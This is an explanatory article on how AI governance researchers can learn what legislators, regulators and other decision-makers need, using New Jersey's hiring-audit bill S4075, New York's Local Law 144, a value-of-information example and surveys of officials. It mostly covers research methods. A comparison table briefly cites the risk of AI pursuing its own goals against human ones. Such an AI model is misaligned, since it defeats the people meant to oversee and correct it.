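# Stakeholder engagement in AI governance research: finding out what decision-makers need

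## What does it mean for AI risk research to meet a decision need?

Stakeholder engagement in AI governance research means finding out what people who make decisions about AI, or live with the results, need to know, and letting the answers shape the research. AI risk research here means work that identifies, measures or ranks harms from AI, or assesses ways to reduce them. Researchers hope that much of this work will change what a legislator, regulator or company decides. Whether it does depends partly on its quality and partly on whether it answers a question that somebody with power has to settle. American social scientists studied this second condition in the 1970s, when many of them were disappointed by how little government seemed to use their findings.

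### A topic and a decision

A state senator in New Jersey may well be interested in "AI bias", a topic that hundreds of papers would fit. The senator also has to decide whether this session's bill should require outside audits of hiring software, and in what form. The bill, the Fair AI Regulations Act (S4075), would bar employers from using automated systems in decisions such as hiring and firing until an independent auditor has assessed them. The state's Senate Labor Committee voted 5–0 on 1 October 2026 to send it to the budget committee, according to National Law Review's *New Regulation on Employer Use of AI-Based Systems in Workplace* (2026).

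There is plenty of evidence that hiring software discriminates. The literature review in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) includes a 2018 report that an internal Amazon tool had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's" and a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan that found gender and race disparities when language models screened résumés. This evidence might change the vote of a senator who doubts that the problem exists, but it doesn't help a senator who already accepts the problem and needs to know whether requiring audits would reduce the discrimination.

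New York City offers the closest thing to a test. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly independent audit for race and gender bias and to post the results. For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers and 155 student investigators checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to job seekers. They could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because each employer largely decides for itself whether its software falls in scope. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have lawyers who read the definition narrowly, or might have run an audit without publishing it. For the same reason, the researchers could not tell whether the law had reduced discrimination, increased it or had no effect.

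This is early data from one city, but it is much closer to what the senator needs. It doesn't show whether audits work, but it identifies the clauses that determine whether anyone will find out. S4075 already differs from the New York law on two of these clauses. Its definition covers almost any data analysis that informs an employment decision, and assessments would go into a public registry. Its auditors would also have to confirm that a tool serves an allowed purpose with the least intrusion and the least data, whereas New York's audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups.

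A *decision need* is information that could change which option a decision-maker picks and that arrives in time and in a usable form. A *decision-maker* is a person or body with the power to choose among courses of action on AI. A *stakeholder* is anyone who can affect such a decision or is affected by it, such as the senator or an applicant in Newark whose résumé the software rejects. *Engagement* is any planned contact with intended users or affected people that is meant to inform research, from a single interview to joint authorship.

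What decision-makers say they need can differ from what would change their decision and from what they use. A senator's office might ask for a briefing on AI bias, change its position only in response to evidence about audits, and cite a newspaper story. Interviews and surveys mostly capture what decision-makers say they need, so researchers need other methods to find out what would change their decision and what they use.

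### Who decides what, and when

Seven kinds of decision-maker recur in AI governance. The time scales below are rough, and a crisis can shorten any of them to days.

| Decision-maker | A typical decision | Usual time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Whether a bill should require outside audits of hiring software | One session, often two years |
| Regulators | Which tools an audit rule covers | Several months to two years of rule-making |
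| Government AI institutes (public bodies that test advanced models) | Which dangerous abilities to test for before a model's release | Days to weeks |
| Developers | Whether to release a model, and with what safeguards | Weeks to months |
| Companies that deploy AI | Whether to buy, keep or drop a screening tool | A contract or budget cycle, often a year |
| Campaign groups | Whether to endorse a bill or press for amendments | Days to weeks around a bill's introduction |
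| Research funders | Which questions to pay for | Yearly calls, with grants lasting several years |

Good research can fail to meet a decision need because of timing alone. BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, records that an earlier New Jersey bill on independent bias audits was introduced in February 2024 and died on 12 January 2026. A bill with the same purpose, described in LegiPlex's *New Jersey Assembly Bill A1021*, appeared the next day. A study published that week would have been too late for the first bill, though early for the second. Regulators give researchers more time. New York's council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and the city agency in charge didn't issue its final rules until April 2023, after two rounds of public comment.

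Campaign groups often have the least time to decide. When Democrats in Congress reintroduced the AI Civil Rights Act, which includes independent audits, civil rights and labour organisations had to decide whether to back it while Republicans were weighing a moratorium on state AI laws, as MeriTalk's *AI Civil Rights Act Returns as GOP Weighs Another Moratorium* (2025) reported. An employer in New Jersey would have far longer under S4075, which would take effect 18 months after enactment and allow six more months to get existing tools assessed. The employer's difficulty would be getting information, since a firm that buys software off the shelf may be unable to find out from the vendor how the product was built.

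### What counts as using research

The definition of a decision need assumes that research can change a choice, but research is also used in other ways. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises the 1979 article in which Carol Weiss, an American scholar of policy research, separated seven meanings of "use". Later writers usually work with three broader kinds. In *instrumental use*, research directly changes a specific decision. In *conceptual use*, which Weiss discussed under the name "enlightenment", research changes how people understand a problem, but no decision can be traced to it. In *symbolic use*, people cite research to support a position they have already taken, which includes much of what Weiss called political and tactical use.

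Weiss thought instrumental use was rare because it requires many conditions to hold at once. People with the authority to decide must face a well-defined decision on an issue that depends at least partly on information, and someone must have identified what information is missing. The research must then supply that information while the question is still open, with clear and strong findings in terms that fit the options. It must also avoid conflicting with strong political interests.

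The New Jersey bill satisfies the early items on that list. It does badly on strength of findings, since nobody has shown what audits do to discrimination, and probably on political interests too, because employers would bear the cost. New York City has enacted *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders research into the effects of algorithmic tools on employees. That research would be useful, but a New Jersey legislator would still need to know what audits do to the tools.

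Conceptual use requires less of research. A senator who has read about biased screening for several years may come to see hiring software as a civil rights matter rather than office equipment, and no single study will get the credit. Conaway, who has worked between research and education policy, cites Weiss's earlier remark that officials use research mostly to orient themselves to a problem. Weiss did not think this was entirely harmless. Wrong generalisations enter policy debate as easily as sound ones, and a vivid case spreads further than a careful one. The Amazon story, for example, concerns one company's internal tool and would be a poor guide to how common biased screening is.

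Symbolic use, in which people cite research to support a position they already hold, requires only a quotable number. An opponent of S4075 could cite 18 audits among 391 employers as proof that audit laws fail, and a supporter could cite the same figure as proof that New York drafted its law too loosely. Weiss was fairly relaxed about this kind of use, observing that findings are more likely to make a difference when partisans are ready to use them.

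All this makes it harder to judge whether research has met a need. Researchers who count only traceable decisions will miss a good deal of influence, but claims of conceptual influence are hard to disprove.

### The distance between researchers and users

In 1979, the American social scientist Nathan Caplan proposed that so little research reaches policy because researchers and policymakers form "two communities" with different values, rewards and languages, and so misread each other. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research* recounts that Caplan drew on C. P. Snow's contrast between the "two cultures" of science and the humanities.

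Under Local Law 144, a "bias audit" compares selection rates across race and gender. If a tool passes 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women, the ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice, treats any lower ratio as a sign of possible discrimination. *Null Compliance* rejects the law's label as misleading and uses "disparate impact audit" instead, since the calculation covers one type of bias and few groups. Nearly all the posted audits came out above 0.8. A senator's aide could take that as good news about hiring software, but a researcher would first ask which employers had chosen to post.

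If Caplan was right, the remedy is more contact between the two sides, through plainer writing, training, and meetings at which each learns how the other works. But contact also has drawbacks, and the standard account of them comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), who studied water management, El Niño forecasting, crop research and fisheries in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*. They concluded that information influences action only if its users find it adequate in three respects. *Salience* is its relevance to the choice the user faces. *Credibility* is its technical trustworthiness in the user's eyes. *Legitimacy* is the user's sense that the process behind it was fair and took account of the right people's concerns. Information must reach a minimum level of each, and more of one does not make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large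 expert report, went largely unread by the governments it was meant for because it did not address their questions.

Different audiences also judge the same work differently. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, collected audits done under the New York law and discussed its weak points, including the data requirements, the groups covered and the choice of metrics. They wrote for other cities and states drafting similar laws, so salience is high. They also run an auditing company, Eticas, and built software that helps employers comply. A legislator who cannot check the statistics will judge credibility by proxy, as Cash and colleagues noted people generally do, and will see a firm that gains when more places require audits. The firm's list of problems may be right, but it will persuade more people once someone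 without a stake confirms it.

Improving one of the three qualities can weaken another. Suppose a university team lets Senate staff choose the questions for a new audit study. The answers will be more relevant to the bill, but employers will find it easier to call the study political. If the team keeps the staff out to protect its reputation, it may measure something that no clause of the bill depends on. Involving employers could give the team access to data but lose it the trust of worker groups. Sometimes one step improves several qualities. Job seekers who try to find the notices can tell researchers things about the law that no audit report contains, and including them makes the process look fairer.

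Cash and colleagues admitted they had no formula for the balance. Their best example is a groundwater project in southwest Nebraska, where farmers and state managers set the questions, federal scientists built the model under peer review, and local officials trusted by both sides carried messages between them. That arrangement had been developing since the 1970s. A two-year legislative session is too short to build one like it unless the relationships already exist when the bill is introduced.

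### Supply and demand

Those ideas concern a given piece of research and its users, whereas Sarewitz and Pielke's *The Neglected Heart of Science Policy* looks at the people who decide what research gets done. It treats research as a supply of knowledge and its potential users as the demand, and argues that funders rarely check whether the two match. Its example is the US federal climate science programme, which spent more than $25 billion between 1989 and 2003 with the stated purpose of producing usable knowledge. Scientific bodies set nearly all of the programme's agenda, and farmers, city planners and water managers had little say.

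Their proposed method has four parts: map who the users are and what they can use, map what researchers produce, compare the maps, and study how the institutions that have to reconcile the two, such as federal agencies and congressional committees, make and justify their decisions. The comparison shows where relevant research reaches people who can use it. It also shows missed opportunities, where users lack information that researchers could provide, or where useful information exists but nobody uses it.

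For hiring audits, the exercise shows that researchers have supplied many demonstrations that screening tools can discriminate, but little evidence on whether a legal duty to audit changes the tools or who gets hired. A funder could help fill this gap, but money would not be enough, because the New York law lets employers withhold the facts a study would need. A public registry like the one S4075 proposes would make the research easier. The evidence available to the next legislature therefore depends partly on what this one decides, which the comparison to a market tends to hide.

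### The political objection

Caplan's account, and much of the advice that follows from it, treats unused research as a failure of understanding. Critics reply that policymaking is political, so better communication alone may change little. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research* counts ideology as a valid part of the policy process alongside evidence, and prefers the term "evidence-informed" policy. Yanovitzky and Akinwumi, in *Guiding State AI Policy with Actionable Data-Driven Insights*, make a similar point about state AI laws, and judge most schemes for getting research into policy too rigid and linear to work consistently. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, criticised the habit of imagining a single policymaker who has a question, looks up the research and applies it. S4075, for example, has to get through committees, two chambers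 and a governor, and the people involved will not share the same doubts.

Colorado replaced an AI law that had never taken effect, so nobody could have known how well it worked. The law, enacted in May 2024, required care against algorithmic discrimination, including in hiring. Legislators postponed it, and in April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, joined by the US Department of Justice, challenged it in court on free speech and other constitutional grounds. A clearer briefing on audits would not have addressed the free speech claim. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, as National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) recounts.

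The objection is a strong reason to doubt that contact will settle such fights, but a weaker reason to give up on contact. *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with the US Congress in which outreach raised the value staff placed on research for understanding issues, though not for directly deciding them. Weiss, though sceptical, allowed that single studies sometimes change decisions, usually narrow and low-level ones. The New Jersey bill contains several decisions of that kind. Whether to regulate employers at all is a question of interests and values, but the New York findings could still change a vote on the drafting questions of who determines that a tool is in scope, where the reports go, and whether vendors must hand over their data.

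## How can researchers find out what decision-makers need?

A researcher who wants to help with the New Jersey audit bill has to find out which clauses are still undecided, who can change them, and what evidence those people would act on. The researcher can interview or survey officials, bring them together in a workshop, read what their institutions publish, work alongside them, or track what they request and open. Most of these methods record *stated demand*, which is what people say they want. *Revealed demand* is what they request, pay for, open or act on. Neither is the same as a decision need, because a legislator can ask for a report, read it and vote as they would have without it.

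### What a study would be worth

Decision theory has an exact measure of how much a study would help someone choose. The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after seeing a study rather than before it:

value of a study = (expected result of the best choice after each possible finding, averaged over the findings) − (expected result of the best choice now)

In a hypothetical example, a regulator must decide whether to require audits of hiring software. Requiring audits costs $30 million. The regulator thinks there is a 0.4 probability that the systems are harmful, in which case audits would avert $100 million of harm. If the systems are harmless, audits would avert nothing.

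| Choice | If harmful (0.4) | If harmless (0.6) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require audits | 70 | −30 | 10 |
| Do not require them | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given what it knows now, the regulator should require audits, which gives an expected result of 10. With perfect information, it would require them only if the systems were harmful, and the expected result would be 0.4 × 70 = 28. A study can therefore be worth at most 18, the difference between the two results.

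Real studies make mistakes, so suppose the study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the systems are harmful. The probability that it finds harm is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If it finds harm, the probability that the systems are harmful rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and the regulator requires audits. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.08/0.56, or about 0.14, and the regulator does not require them. The expected result is 0.32 × 70 − 0.12 × 30 = 18.8, compared with 10 without the study, so the study is worth 8.8.

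Audits are worth requiring whenever the probability of harm is above 0.3, so a study has value only if it could move the regulator's estimate across that threshold. A study that is right 60% of the time can't, because even a reassuring result would leave the estimate at about 0.31. The better study wouldn't help a regulator who starts at 0.9, because a reassuring result would only lower the estimate to 0.69. The study also has no value if it arrives after the vote or if the regulator lacks the power to require audits.

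The calculation assumes that waiting causes no loss. If the loss from delay would exceed 8.8, the regulator should act without the study. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that this will often be true of AI, because decisive information may appear only once intervention has become more expensive or less effective, and because losses from delay multiply when a risk spreads quickly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that too high a standard of proof can make evidence harder to gather. That argument fits hiring audits fairly well, because New York's law lets employers withhold so much.

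Few officials could supply these probabilities, but researchers can still use the calculation to decide what to ask: what options the official has, which one they lean toward, what finding would reverse that, when they must decide, and what powers they have.

### Interviews about a recent decision

Officials give more useful answers when they reconstruct a decision they have just made than when they are asked a general question such as "What evidence do you need on AI?" Williamson, Makkar and Redman (2019), in *How was research engaged with and used*, used this approach with six health agencies in Sydney. In each of six rounds, six months apart, they asked every agency for four policy documents that it had signed off in the previous six months. They then spent 30 to 60 minutes interviewing the person who had done most to produce each one. The interview, which *Organisational capacity and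 its relationship to research use* also describes, covers whether research informed the document, how the person found, assessed and used that research, and what helped or hindered them.

The 131 interviews showed that a general survey of "barriers" could be misleading. Officials often mentioned lack of time, poor access to journals and a shortage of relevant research, but neither the number nor the type of barriers they named predicted how much research went into a document. Staff at the agency that used research least were also the least likely to name any barrier, apparently because they often hadn't considered looking for research. In a survey of barriers, that agency would have appeared to have the fewest problems.

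The officials scored highest on using research to persuade others or justify a decision, averaging 6.9 out of 9, compared with 5.8 for using it to shape the policy directly. One thought the steering committee would still have been stuck without research. That official needed evidence that would satisfy the committee, which may not be the same evidence that would change the official's own mind.

One weakness of this method is that the agencies chose both the documents and the interviewees, who were describing their own work. The method also covers only past decisions, and the next one may depend on something else. Still, people remember one recent document better than they remember five years of policy work.

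The wording of interview questions can influence the answers. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) includes a guide for an AI system that interviews people about government and AI. The system asks whether any political action is needed and, if so, what kind, then asks about ten follow-up questions. It must not suggest specific policies. This keeps the researchers' ideas out of the answers, but it misses needs that people can't name without help.

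*AI Skills for Life and Work* (Seaman, Douglas and Radukic, 2026) reports on three-hour online workshops that the polling company Ipsos held for the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The 105 participants could discuss expert skills such as coding. They did not think of critical thinking and communication at first, but considered them important once someone raised them. They may have recognised a real need, or they may have just agreed with a sensible suggestion. An interviewer can deal with this by asking the open question first, writing down the answer, and only then showing a list. The two sets of answers should be reported separately.

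### Workshops that collect and rank questions

William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, developed a way for a large group of users to write a research agenda together. *Methods for collaboratively identifying research priorities and emerging issues* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2011) describes several exercises of this kind. For the first, on British ecology, participants canvassed their professional networks and collected 1,003 questions from 654 people. The organisers sorted these into 12 themes and held a two-day workshop for 39 people from government agencies, non-governmental organisations and universities.

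On the first day, policymakers (here including people in non-profit organisations) stuck gold stars on roughly the top tenth of the questions in each theme and silver stars on the next tenth. Removing the questions without stars left 188, which smaller groups cut to 100 on the second day. The academics could not vote, but they helped with wording and pointed out questions that research had already answered.

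The method depends on strict criteria for questions. A research team must be able to answer each question with a realistic design, and the answer must be factual rather than a matter of values. The question must address an important gap in knowledge and can't be just a general topic. Its answer can't be "it all depends" and usually shouldn't be yes or no. A question about an intervention must name a subject, the intervention and a measurable outcome. "AI bias in hiring" fails because it is a general topic, and "Should employers use screening software?" fails because the answer depends on values. "How much does a yearly outside audit change the selection rates of women and men over two years?" would pass.

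In the first exercise run by Sutherland and colleagues, participants voted by placing stars in view of one another, so in later exercises each participant did the first round of scoring alone, before the workshop. In one exercise on emerging issues, the person who proposed an issue could not speak until two others had. They found that about 40 people was a comfortable upper limit, with groups of 8 to 12 for detailed discussion. Policymakers were especially likely to cancel late.

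Voting also favours broad questions, which more people can support but researchers and policymakers find less useful. The list also depends on who takes part. In *A Collaboratively-Derived Science-Policy Research Agenda*, Dusic, Doubleday and colleagues worked with 52 participants to find questions about the relationship between science and policy itself. In AI governance, participants in a policy summit produced the agenda in Dignum, Régis and colleagues' *Roadmap for AI policy research* (2024), and the non-profit Partnership on AI set up a steering committee to identify key questions for policymaking. Readers should check whether legislators had a vote before treating any such list as a record of what legislators need. Delphi studies, in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's, have the same problem.

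An agreed question also differs from a decision need, since it has no deadline and no particular person waiting for the answer. Sutherland and colleagues thought it too early to judge the effect of their exercises on policy, but reported that the British list was the most downloaded paper ever from any British Ecological Society journal and that the UK's marine science strategy had based priority questions on it. The strategy is better evidence of an effect on policy, because it shows a government body using the list.

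### Surveys

Once researchers have a list of questions, they can use a survey to find out how a much larger group ranks them. People asked to rate items one by one tend to call most of them important. Best–worst scaling avoids this by showing people a few items at a time and asking which is most important and which is least. Sutherland and colleagues kept their American and Canadian lists to 40 questions partly because that is close to the maximum for such a survey. They wanted to test whether senior civil servants ranked the questions differently from operational staff, since a difference would matter to anyone who relies on junior officials.

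Small differences in framing can change what a survey finds. Participants in the Ipsos workshops thought AI tools were easy to use, but only 21% of people in a related public survey felt confident about using AI in daily life. Seaman and colleagues thought this was probably because the participants were thinking of getting a good result from a product, whereas the survey asked about a wider set of skills. A survey about "evidence on audits" could go wrong in the same way if half the respondents were thinking of financial audits. Surveys work best after interviews have shown what people understand by their terms.

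### Official questions and open calls for comment

Government bodies publish some of their questions. American federal agencies often issue a call for comment before they write a rule or guidance, and anyone may reply. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 40 such calls on AI from ten agencies. The calls drew 13,698 comments, and the researchers analysed the 2,664 that remained after they removed very short submissions, mass campaigns and unusable files.

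An agency's call for comments shows what the agency wants to know, while the replies show what organised groups want it to hear. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society organisations cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Researchers can use the replies to see which evidence a regulator already has and who supplied it. They should be careful about treating the replies as public opinion, since most of the comments that Tran and colleagues excluded as too short came from individuals.

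Tran and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that together show the gap between stated and revealed demand. In a survey, 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But an analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 found that when an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. The officials may well have meant what they said, but agencies have a legal reason to show that they considered a comment even when they reject it, so a citation is weak evidence of influence. Comparing the draft rule with the final one is a better test, although somebody else may have caused the change.

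British government departments publish lists of evidence needs called areas of research interest, which covered more than 1,800 topics by late 2022. Most of DSIT's list is about results it needs in the next two to five years, and the department states that the list is not exhaustive. *Government and academia*, a review by the London think tank Institute for Government, found that more than half of departments had updated their lists since the July 2024 election. The Home Office had not updated its departmental list since June 2019, before Brexit took effect. Some policy staff described the lists as abstract and remote from their daily work. Departments may also leave out needs that are politically sensitive or touch on national security.

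Boaz and Oliver (2023) interviewed 25 researchers, funders, officials and intermediaries for *How well do the UK government's 'areas of research interest' work*. They found that outsiders sometimes had to "decode" an entry in a department's list by talking to the department. One reason may be that analysts or scientific staff usually compile the lists, in consultation with the policy teams who will use the answers.

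A published need doesn't always call for new research. The Institute for Government cites a 2024 study in which 81% of the listed interests matched at least one existing grant from the main public research funder. A match doesn't prove that anyone has answered the question, but it is a reason to check for existing work before starting a new project. *Read the signals to build formal evidence-for-policy frameworks*, written for Ireland's Health Research Board by someone who helped develop the British lists, describes those lists as promising. It also notes that only a small fraction of schemes for connecting research and policy have been evaluated at all.

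### Working inside, and keeping records

A researcher who joins an institution for several months can learn about needs that it will not publish. Ulster University lists one such placement, in DSIT's analysis directorate, from November 2025 to August 2026. The researcher can see which questions come up in meetings, who really decides, and which options were dropped before consultation began. However, confidentiality may prevent the researcher from sharing this with anyone else, and other departments may work differently.

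Researchers' ties to the people they interview also affect the answers they get. Boaz and Oliver had worked with the UK Government Office for Science since 2019, and they interviewed participants in a large evidence exercise they had helped to run. They thought their experience allowed a more detailed discussion, but acknowledged that their involvement would have influenced the responses. People who dislike such exercises were unlikely to be in the sample.

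Records of what people request, download or open avoid some of this, since nobody has to describe their own habits. But requesting or downloading a report takes little effort. An aide may ask for one out of courtesy, and a download count doesn't show whether the reader was a minister or a student. Paying is a stronger signal, as when Brazilian mayors paid to see research findings in an experiment. Counting citations in finished policies understates use, because it misses most conceptual use. However much data researchers collect, records also only show demand for things that exist, so they would miss demand for a study of what audits do to hiring if no one had written it.

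### What two advocates learned from lawmakers

Two accounts of briefing lawmakers on AI risk describe these problems in practical detail. Both come from advocates who wanted lawmakers to take the danger seriously, so neither is a neutral study of what lawmakers need.

Orpheus's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* describes about 50 to 70 meetings with US congressional staff in May and June 2023. Orpheus, then working at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, wanted to raise awareness of AI risks, learn what offices thought and cared about, and get feedback on policy ideas. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* covers briefings of more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025 on behalf of ControlAI, which campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems. About a third were members of the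 House of Commons, and the rest sat in the House of Lords or the devolved legislatures.

Both authors warn that politeness hides what people think. Staff and politicians don't tell a visitor that the meeting wasted their time. They therefore gave more weight to actions, such as introducing a colleague, sending a draft or offering to sponsor an event. When García Martínez brought out recent press articles, parliamentarians often asked to keep them, a small sign of demand for newspaper stories rather than research papers.

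One in three of the British lawmakers agreed to publicly support ControlAI's campaign, including its statement that AI poses an extinction risk. Such public support is politically risky, so it is good evidence that the briefings persuaded lawmakers, or at least reached some who already agreed. It is weak evidence of what information they lacked, because they were responding to a prepared case and a specific request.

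A researcher trying to persuade a decision-maker may respond to a remark differently from one trying to learn. One parliamentarian told García Martínez that if a company's system posed unacceptable risks, the board would stop it. García Martínez advises gently challenging such a belief, for instance by asking whether boards always work perfectly. A researcher trying to learn would ask what the parliamentarian would do if boards did not intervene. If the answer was "vote for outside checks", the parliamentarian would need to know whether boards do intervene, and a study of how they have handled risky releases might meet that need.

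Researchers can also be misled by who agrees to meet them, since people who accept a meeting about AI risk probably differ from those who ignore the invitation. Orpheus emailed technology staff and met those who replied. García Martínez began with parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI, then found that cold approaches worked better than expected. A missing reply is hard to interpret, because García Martínez found that repeated reminders often worked and that the person could simply have a full inbox.

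Orpheus mostly met legislative assistants and correspondents, who usually rank below the legislative director and chief of staff. In some offices a trusted junior staffer handles the whole subject, but in many they can only guess what would change the member's vote. But García Martínez found junior staff more candid than their bosses about what they didn't understand, and recommends trying out new arguments on them first.

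The hardest problem is that people can't ask for information they don't know exists. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Members of the Commons typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Orpheus usually began by asking whether staff had questions, but most preferred to hear the pitch first, so their later questions about extinction, deepfakes or competition with China may partly reflect what Orpheus had just told them.

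Orpheus's most useful finding for researchers is that few offices had a decision to make. About 10% were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Many other staff were interested, even worried, and wanted information, but had no plans to act. Staff often asked for draft legislation, and Orpheus regretted writing a response of more than 20 pages instead of something shorter.

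Answers like these go out of date. In a later note, Orpheus wrote that stressing AI's importance to security had become less useful because policymakers now accepted it, and that explanations of specific threats and concrete legislative text had become more valuable.

### A procedure

No single method is enough, but a small team can combine the cheaper ones. The steps below use New Jersey's S4075 as the example.

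1. List the pending decisions, with a date for each. Legislative trackers, committee agendas and open calls for comment will supply most of them. Two entries might be whether to keep the bill's broad definition of a hiring tool and what the public registry must contain.

2. Find out who holds each decision. The sponsor may control the wording while a committee chair controls whether the bill moves. Check what each person has the power to do. Include offices that oppose the bill, and keep a record of those that refuse to talk.

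3. Ask which options are live and what evidence would change the choice. Start with the last similar decision the person made, then move to this one. Describe two invented findings, such as audits halving the gap in selection rates and audits making no difference, and ask what the person would do after each. If the answer is the same, the study would not meet a decision need in that office. Leave any list of suggested topics until the end.

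4. Check the answers against behaviour. Look at votes, amendments, questions at hearings and the sources the person has cited. A senator who asks for evidence on cost but has supported expensive rules in other fields may have a different worry. If an aide did the talking, put the main question to someone more senior.

5. Return with a draft. One page is enough, with a table of possible results that clearly labels any invented figures. Show an unwelcome result as well as a welcome one, or the meeting becomes a pitch. Then see whether the office corrects the page, passes it on or asks for wording that could go into the bill.

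Sometimes a study's findings would not change what any office does. The research may still be worth doing for its conceptual use, but the team should then present it to funders on those grounds, not as evidence the legislature is waiting for.

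## What do governments and legislators need to know about AI risk?

A researcher can ask a senator's office what it needs for a particular bill. To learn what public officials need more generally, researchers have mostly read what officials publish or polled them on their views. Few have asked officials what information they lack, so much of the evidence about their needs is indirect.

### The reports of US state committees

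*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Gao and colleagues, 2026) searched all 50 US states for committees set up to study AI before the state legislates, and found them in 31. Eighteen had published a report, mostly in 2024, and the paper analyses all 18.

They first sorted what the reports discussed into nine areas, such as health, education and government services. They then gave each report two scores per area, one for benefits and one for risks. A 0 meant no mention, a 1 meant a passing mention, and a 2 meant a substantial discussion, such as a whole section or several examples. Across all the reports, an area could get at most 36 points each for benefits and risks. Government services got 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health got 23 and 17. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture. Across all the areas, benefits scored higher than risks by a margin too large to be chance.

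The committees' goals explain some of this. Fifteen of the 18 wanted the state to govern AI responsibly, but 11 also wanted economic growth and 10 wanted better government services. A committee that has to find uses for AI in state agencies will naturally write a lot about uses.

The researchers then listed every risk that a report mentioned, however briefly, and matched it to the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents. The table compares how often the two groups of documents mention some of these risks.

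| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Disinformation and surveillance at scale | 51% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but its table gives 16%, and only the table's figure matches a whole number of reports (three). The researchers used a lenient statistical cut-off for individual risks, so some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. Chance doesn't explain the gap in the first row. If each committee had independently been as likely as a research document to mention AI pursuing its own goals, the probability that all 18 would leave it out is below one in 100,000. The comparison is still uneven, as Migineishvili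 and colleagues acknowledge, because the repository's documents were chosen for their focus on AI risks and the state reports had other purposes.

State policymakers may care about losing control of AI even if their committees' reports don't mention it. Some committees may have considered the subject and decided that it didn't matter to them, in which case they wouldn't want another paper about it. Others may never have heard a serious case for worrying about it. New Jersey's task force consulted 35 outside participants, of whom 19 came from industry, 11 from universities and only three from civic groups. Committees may also have thought the subject was somebody else's job. Indiana's had to study how state agencies use AI, Wisconsin's dealt with the workforce, and American states have little say over weapons.

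The reports can't show which explanation is right, and the researchers did no interviews. An easy first check would be to compare each report with the law or order that created the committee. If the missing risks mostly fall outside the committees' mandates, low demand is a poor explanation. Researchers could then ask members of the committees with broad mandates whether anyone had raised those risks.

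The reports show legislators' needs more clearly where a committee got stuck. Colorado's committee wanted a more specific definition of "consequential decisions", the term that determined what the state's 2024 AI law covered. Part of the Oregon committee's job was to examine definitions that legislators could use. Many reports recommended rules for "high-risk" systems without saying which systems those were. A study could help by applying several possible definitions to real products and recording which products each definition covers. The same study could help the sponsors of New Jersey's S4075, which defines hiring tools broadly.

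### Surveys of opinion

Surveys reach officials who never sat on a committee, but most ask them what the government should do about AI rather than what they would need to know before deciding.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. Across the two years, 52% thought auditing hiring systems for bias would be a good policy. Views that changed this much in a year have probably changed again since, so these figures are best read as a record of 2022 and 2023.

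One question came close to asking about information needs. When the researchers asked officials whether they would feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, 52% said no and 30% said yes. But 57% thought their local government was unlikely to make such decisions in the next few years. Many of the officials who felt uninformed may therefore not have needed information for a decision, because they didn't expect to make one.

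The "don't know" answers are hard to interpret for a similar reason. About a quarter of officials didn't know how AI would affect international conflict, but a county board doesn't need to know this. A better sign of what officials need to know is that 21% didn't know how AI would affect bias and discrimination in their own community. Hatz and colleagues suggest that future surveys ask policymakers where they feel least informed.

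In December 2021, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, but they didn't publish the results, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, until January 2026. They got answers from 129 offices in 44 states (not including New Jersey), a response rate of about 2%. Of those who answered, 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, 65% thought it better to start regulating now than to wait, and 45% would support a law requiring risk assessments for certain AI products.

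The survey also asked legislators to rank seven groups they might listen to, including companies, advocacy groups and the federal government. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academics and think tanks second on average. Republicans ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did. The high ranking of academics gives researchers some reason to expect both parties to listen to them, but it doesn't show what information legislators need.

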